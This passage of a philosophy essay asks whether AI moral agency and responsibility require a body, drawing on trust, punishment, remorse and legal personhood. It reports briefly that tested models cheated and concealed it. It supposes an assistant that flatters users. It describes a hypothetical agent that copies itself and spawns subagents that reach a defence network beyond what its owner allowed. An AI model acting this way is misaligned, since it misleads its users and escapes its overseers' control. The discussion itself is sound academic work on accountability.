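An assistant with many users could also have a much longer record than any nurse. Kuipers notes that if self-driving cars share the same ethical knowledge, the behaviour of one is evidence about all the others. The woman could likewise learn from what the assistant told thousands of other patients. But their experience is evidence for her only if the assistant treats her as it treated them. An assistant that told each user what they wanted to hear might satisfy them all without deserving their trust. Consistency means giving the same weight to the same facts, since a patient with kidney disease may need different advice from one without it. The record also loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, because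 the new one may behave differently even if the assistant looks the same.

Explanations help if they are accurate. But the models that cheated in the AI Security Institute's tests often didn't admit it afterwards, so an assistant's account of its own conduct isn't very good evidence. An explanation that someone can check is better. If the assistant says the tablet is safe with food and cites the line in the leaflet, the woman or the nurse can read it, and each check adds to the assistant's record.

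She can't check how the assistant handles some of what she entrusts to it. If she tells it about the hidden pills and her daughter uses the same assistant, she has to trust it not to reveal the secret when her daughter asks. A technical barrier between the two accounts would let her rely on its silence. But she may also want it to raise the alarm if she becomes seriously ill. For that, it needs the discretion Baier described and the judgment to know how far that discretion goes.

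## Whether being held responsible requires a body

A good record helps the woman predict whether the assistant will be right, but it doesn't settle who should answer for a mistake. Suppose the assistant says that her heart tablet is safe with grapefruit juice, and she ends up in hospital. If the nurse had given the same advice, she would have to explain herself, accept blame if she had been careless, and try to make amends. Many philosophers think that a being that can't answer for its conduct in this way isn't a moral agent, however good its advice usually is.

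Some people who think moral agents need a body also think that being held responsible requires one. They argue that a body gives others something to punish and that an agent needs one to feel remorse. Its face and voice let others tell whether the remorse is real. A body also marks out one individual over time, whereas anyone with the files can copy software.

People who can't move or speak are a useful test of these claims, and so are corporations. A person with locked-in syndrome can feel but barely move, yet she can still do wrong. If she used her eyes to spell out a false accusation of theft against her carer, her paralysis would not excuse her. Corporations are a less clear-cut case. A corporation has no body of its own, yet courts fine it and customers blame it. But it consists of people who do have bodies, so it can show only that the party held responsible doesn't need a separate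 body of its own.

### Something to punish

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", because losing freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* similarly argues that praise and blame are rational responses only to beings that can feel something like pride or shame.

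These objections are about feeling, so a body matters only if feeling requires one. Having a body that can suffer also isn't enough for responsibility. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) give the example of a bear that steals food from campers. The campers could hurt the bear, but it wouldn't deserve blame, because moral requirements don't apply to it.

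No one can imprison a corporation, but a court can take its money or stop it trading. Whether this counts as punishment depends on what punishment is for. If the aim is to make the wrongdoer suffer, a fine reaches only the people who own the company or work for it, but deterrence doesn't require anyone to suffer. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue on these grounds that the law should penalise AI agents directly. An agent that competently pursues a goal, whether or not it is conscious, will avoid an action if the likely penalty would set the goal back more than the action would advance it.

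Suppose an agent that weighs only its own gains and losses could gain 100 units of money or computing time by committing a fraud, with a 30% chance of getting caught and losing 400. Its expected loss is 0.3 × 400 = 120, which is more than the gain, so it refrains. If the chance of getting caught fell to 20%, the expected loss would be 80, and it would commit the fraud. A morally competent agent would still refuse, because of the people it would be cheating. Being open to penalties can therefore make an agent behave better without making it more morally competent.

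Véliz also worries that blaming machines will let off the people who design and deploy them. Arbel and colleagues want to hold those people liable too, but think this won't be enough. They imagine a legal system that could punish Walmart for an employee's murderous rampage but could not punish the employee. The employee knows what he is planning and can prevent it by not doing it, whereas his managers may have no way of finding out.

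What counts as a punishment depends partly on the body. In *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, McKeown describes a prisoner shackled to a wall and points out that much of the wrong lies in preventing him from acting on his preferences. Shackles would add little for someone already paralysed, but that person would mind losing visitors or the device they use to spell out words. Taking away a software agent's computing time or internet access would matter to it only if it had goals that depended on them.

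### Finding the one who did it

The nurse who gave bad advice on Monday is easy to identify on Thursday because she still has the same body, which nobody else has. Software can be harder to identify, as Arbel and colleagues illustrate with a story set in 2030. A householder lets an AI agent improve his internet connection. The agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out cheap open-source agents. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. The open-source agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection.

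They say the law would need two kinds of identity to deal with such cases. Thin identity connects each action to a human who may have to answer for it. Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself, as a lasting unit with coherent goals, so that the penalty falls on the agent that did wrong. If investigators couldn't tell the fraudulent agent from nine similar ones, and fined one of the ten at random, its expected loss would drop from 120 to 12. But if all ten had the same goal, fining any of them would set back that goal. For deterrence, the boundaries that matter are those between sets of goals, and these may not match the boundaries between machines or copies.

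Corporations can be held responsible without bodies because they have names, assets and entries in a register. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that a corporation has to register a new subsidiary, which then has its own legal identity and directors. An AI agent can currently create other agents with no registration and no record of the authority they act under, and the person legally responsible for them may not know they exist.

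Arbel and colleagues propose a legal entity, the "A-corp", that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An action would count as the A-corp's only if it carried a secure digital certificate, which the AI manager could share in limited ways with other agents. A manager that gave too much power to agents with different goals would risk losing the A-corp's money and computing time. Arbel and colleagues expect badly organised A-corps to go bankrupt, leaving those that pursue coherent goals and respond to penalties.

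The certificate is a plausible way to link actions to owners. The prediction about coherent goals is more speculative, because it assumes that competition will remove badly organised A-corps before they do serious harm. The managers might also abandon a heavily fined A-corp and start another, as some company directors do. But the proposal doesn't require robots, and giving each agent a robot body wouldn't solve the problem if its software could move to another.

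Registration also doesn't settle what a copy owes for what its original did. Suppose the assistant's developer copies it onto a thousand phones after it gives the advice about grapefruit juice. Every copy has a reason to correct the mistake, since it would otherwise repeat it, but the woman should be compensated only once. Ordinary ideas about guilt offer little help here because people can't be copied.

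### Remorse that others can recognise

An agent can be found and penalised without being sorry. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to argue that a machine can't be sorry. He begins with a man named Adam, whose father is in a coma. With further treatment, the father would probably live for another decade in worse health. Without it, he would probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam consults an app trained on ethics journals and interviews with ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well.

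Sparrow expects readers to find Adam's thinking shallow, though nobody would criticise a man for letting an app calculate his mortgage payments or for trusting a good mechanic about his engine. Sparrow thinks the difference is that a moral decision belongs to a particular person. Adam can take advice but can't hand over the decision, and any remorse he later feels will be about what he himself did.

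A machine could face a moral decision in this sense only if it made sense to say that guilt had ruined its life or that forgiveness had transformed it, and if people could tell its real remorse from pretence. Sparrow says that people usually see each other's feelings in their faces and bodies rather than inferring them from evidence. With a machine, no amount of output could remove the doubt about whether it matched any inner feeling. He concludes that remorse is intelligible only in creatures with bodies and faces about as expressive as human ones. He also suspects that if something had such a body and a place in people's daily lives, it would be unclear whether it was still a machine.

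Sparrow makes a similar argument about moral authority. If the woman is thinking about stopping treatment, she may take advice more seriously from a nurse who sat with her own dying mother, because the nurse's life and way of speaking give her words authority. Words that are profound coming from the nurse can be banal when printed on a tea towel. A machine has no such life, so Sparrow thinks it can advise the woman only as a book can. This may limit machines less than he suggests, since people have found wisdom in anonymous books without knowing anything about the author's face or life.

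The locked-in accuser is a harder case for Sparrow. Her face shows nothing, but suppose she spends an afternoon spelling out a retraction, asks the carer to come back and accepts that he may refuse. People would have good reason to believe that she was sorry. Sparrow could reply that they already know she is human, and that human faces normally show remorse. If so, an individual can be recognisably remorseful without an expressive body, as long as others accept that she is the kind of being that feels remorse. People might not accept that a machine is that kind of being even if it had an expressive face, since its designers choose its expressions.

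Corporations raise a different problem, because people don't expect them to feel guilty. If a drug company sells a contaminated batch, people expect it to recall the drug, compensate the patients and change its procedures, and they hold it responsible if it doesn't. Sparrow says that those who think machines can be responsible are using an "attenuated" notion of responsibility, and he could say the same about companies. An AI system might then be able to answer for its conduct as a company does, without anyone supposing that it felt guilty. Something would still be missing for a parent whose child had died from the drug and who wanted somebody to be sorry, although a company, unlike an AI system, can at least send a person to apologize.

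### The permissive view and its critics

It is much easier to be a moral agent if responsibility isn't part of the definition. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) require only that an agent be interactive (it responds to a stimulus by changing its state), autonomous (it can change its state without a stimulus) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which its state changes). Such an agent is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil.

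An observer judges such an agent by setting a threshold for some feature of its behaviour. The agent is good if all its actions stay within the threshold and evil otherwise. Suppose a pill dispenser learns when the woman is usually awake and adjusts its timing. If the threshold is her maximum daily dose, a single overdose makes the dispenser evil.

Whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer chooses to consider. The woman sees a dispenser that changes its own rules. An engineer reading the code may see one fixed learning program that produces all the changes, and so may not consider the dispenser adaptable. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals and organisations can also be moral agents. They call the result "mind-less morality", and it requires neither a mind nor a body.

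Véliz objects that a tornado also operates without human help, so this kind of autonomy isn't evidence of moral agency. Floridi and Sanders distinguish being accountable for something, which only means being its source, from being responsible for it, which requires the right intentions. Véliz replies that calling someone a moral agent already means treating them as open to praise and blame. Formosa and colleagues use the three criteria to describe only basic agency, which even bacteria have. They doubt that current AI systems have even basic agency, partly because they think agency develops through a body's continual exchange with its surroundings. But they don't rule out that a limited kind of artificial moral agent could exist in the future without being conscious.

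The permissive view could help people decide which machines to monitor or switch off. It isn't a reply to the argument that responsibility requires a body, because the moral agents it covers don't have to be responsible for anything. Calling the dispenser evil also tells people little more than calling it dangerous.

### Semler's robot and Véliz's zombies

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, calls definitions like Floridi and Sanders's highly revisionary and sets a stricter standard. For her, a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. She imagines a team of philosophers helping to build a robot that meets this standard but has no conscious experience. It would need four capacities, and she argues that none of them requires consciousness:

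- Action. An intentional action comes from beliefs, desires and intentions, and these need not feel like anything. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, or want a marker so that she can write on a whiteboard, without any accompanying experience.
- Moral concepts. A robot that had never felt pain would lack part of the concept of pain. But it could know that people in pain want it to stop, how pain affects what they do, and that causing it is bad.
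- Responsiveness to moral reasons. The robot must notice what matters morally, treat it as a reason and adjust its decision. If the quickest way home would injure a bystander, it must count the injury against that route and be able to choose another.
- Moral understanding. The robot must be able to follow and give explanations of why something is wrong, and apply them to similar new cases.

Semler then imagines a "zombie", a being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. The zombie has harmed someone, knows that this was wrong, can explain why and offers to compensate the victim. Semler sees no good reason to deny that it is responsible just because it doesn't know what being harmed feels like.

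Véliz argues that a being that can't feel isn't a moral agent. Suppose a woman tells a zombie that it is standing on her foot and hurting her. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz doubts that it would move for the reason the woman gave. She thinks people guide their actions by imagining the pleasure or pain they might cause, sometimes flinching at the thought. On her view, they must have felt something to do this, though not necessarily the same pain. Véliz concludes that beings that can't feel can't value anything, and so can't act for moral reasons.

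Véliz also cites psychopaths, who may be highly intelligent but lack remorse and sympathy. Semler replies that psychopaths may be moral agents who behave badly, or that they may fall short of moral agency because of other problems with governing themselves.

Some of Véliz's argument concerns older technology. She wrote in 2021 that people can't persuade an algorithm with good reasons and can only program it. A current language model will often change its advice when the woman explains that her pills are the wrong colour. Véliz can still say that the explanation isn't a reason for the model, since nothing matters to it, but how models behave in conversation no longer supports her as it once might have.

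The remaining disagreement is about why some experience of pain should be necessary when no particular experience is. Semler points out that people can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus without any idea of what its suffering is like. Véliz can answer that these people have at least suffered themselves. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, so her claim is partly speculative. She also accepts that her argument won't convince philosophers who base responsibility on emotion. Her case is stronger for knowing what is wrong and acting on that knowledge than for blame, because part of the point of blaming people is to make them feel what they did.

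Véliz thinks responsibility requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She tentatively adds that a sentient machine would probably need a body like ours. She mentions racing hearts and goose bumps, and says that perhaps only biological bodies can feel. If Semler is right, responsibility doesn't require sentience, so whether sentience needs a body doesn't matter for responsibility. Semler also rejects a definition by Wallach and the philosopher Shannon Vallor that requires a "richly embodied" understanding of moral life, because most people may not have one. But Semler doesn't show that an agent could acquire the four capacities without ever having had a body.

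Semler's *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025) argues that some decisions should stay with human agents even if a machine had all four. A moral agent that isn't conscious would differ from people in moral status and emotions, and these differences affect relationships and responsibility. If the woman could no longer speak for herself, for example, her daughter might reasonably want someone who could grieve for her to decide about further treatment. Giving the machine a body wouldn't remove this objection if it still felt nothing.

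In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (2025), Semler distinguishes agents whose actions can be wrong from agents who can also be responsible for them, and argues that existing AI systems are neither. She thinks they have no mental states and therefore can't act intentionally. She also argues that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even if their output is accurate, because what should have been a moral action becomes mere behaviour.

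### Owning a commitment

The assistant might promise to remind the woman about her tablet at nine. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that language models can't own such commitments and so can't be responsible for breaking them. He holds that a responsible agent must recognise its actions as its own and have thoughts that mean something to the agent itself. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned, but it hasn't made a mistake in the way a person might.

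Keshet thinks a language model's words are like the thermometer's reading. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and a sampling procedure picks one. The same question can therefore produce different answers, but only by chance. He is right that randomness isn't choice. But a developer can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable word, and we still wouldn't know whether the model's calculation involves anything like weighing reasons. Keshet says it doesn't, even when the model writes out several lines of reasoning and compares them, because the process is still statistical selection. That conclusion depends on his view of meaning more than on sampling.

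A body matters to Keshet only because he accepts the grounding objection to learning meaning from text. He extends the objection to models that also process images or sound, because he considers their grounding too limited. A robot might be better grounded, but it would still need to recognise its actions as its own, and it is unclear what would show that it did. If the assistant remembered its promise, noticed that it had missed nine o'clock and apologised, Keshet could still say that it only looked committed.

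Another view is that no inner capacity could make a machine responsible, because responsibility is a position within a human practice. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that making a commitment means taking part in a practice in which others can challenge you, penalise you and withdraw your standing. This is somewhat like nursing, where even a skilled nurse isn't a registered nurse until the regulator registers her, and the regulator can strike her off. Fenoglio says that making models more capable or giving them bodies would bring them no closer to having this standing. He leaves open whether future institutions could give it to them.

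This account fits corporations well, since legislators and courts gave them their standing. An A-corp might be an early version of the institution that Fenoglio leaves room for. But a practice can also give standing to something that can't use it. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing children. The pigs had bodies to punish and a recognised place in the proceedings, but they couldn't understand the charge. An agent still seems to need some capacity to grasp and respond to reasons, whatever standing others give it.

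In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) return to capacities, but require different ones. They use John Rawls's account of a person as someone with two moral powers, a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that an AI system could in principle have both without being sentient, and would then be a person who could make claims on others. They recognise that current systems can reason well, cooperate reliably and reflect capably on moral questions. But they don't think this normative competence amounts to the two powers, which have to be robust and stable. Developers would probably have to design systems specifically to have these powers.

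The two powers also require persistence, because a person exercises them over a whole life. A copy of a language model that runs for a few minutes might be sentient, but Howells-Whitaker and Lazar think it much less clear that it could be a person. A human body provides this persistence by default, while software would need lasting memory and stable aims. They don't make a body a condition of personhood, but they think artificial persons would differ from people in what makes them the same individual over time, what they need to keep existing and why they cooperate, so they shouldn't simply have the same rights and duties.

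### Different bodies, different excuses

McKeown gives a reason to expect those duties to differ. He argues that a being's physical form shapes what it can do, and therefore what it prefers and values. His main concern is what people would owe to artificial beings with minds, but the point also applies to what such beings would owe to people. His example is the film *Her*, in which a man called Theodore falls in love with Samantha, an operating system spread across a computer network. Samantha admits to romantic relationships with hundreds of other people and says this takes nothing away from her love for Theodore, but he can't understand how that could be.

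The film example suggests how a norm can depend on a body. One reason people expect exclusive attention from a partner is that a person can be in only one place at a time. A film isn't evidence about real machines, though, and McKeown warns against relying on fiction too much. He thinks every mind must run on something physical, so even the text-only assistant has a physical form that affects what it can do. His claim doesn't imply that every agent needs a body in the ordinary sense.

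Physical form also affects which excuses are acceptable. If the nurse misses the woman's call because she is with another patient, she has a good excuse, but an assistant that can talk to thousands of people at once can't use it. If the woman falls, nobody can blame the assistant, or a paralysed visitor in the next chair, for failing to catch her. But if either of them heard her fall and could have called the nurse, they would need to explain why they didn't.
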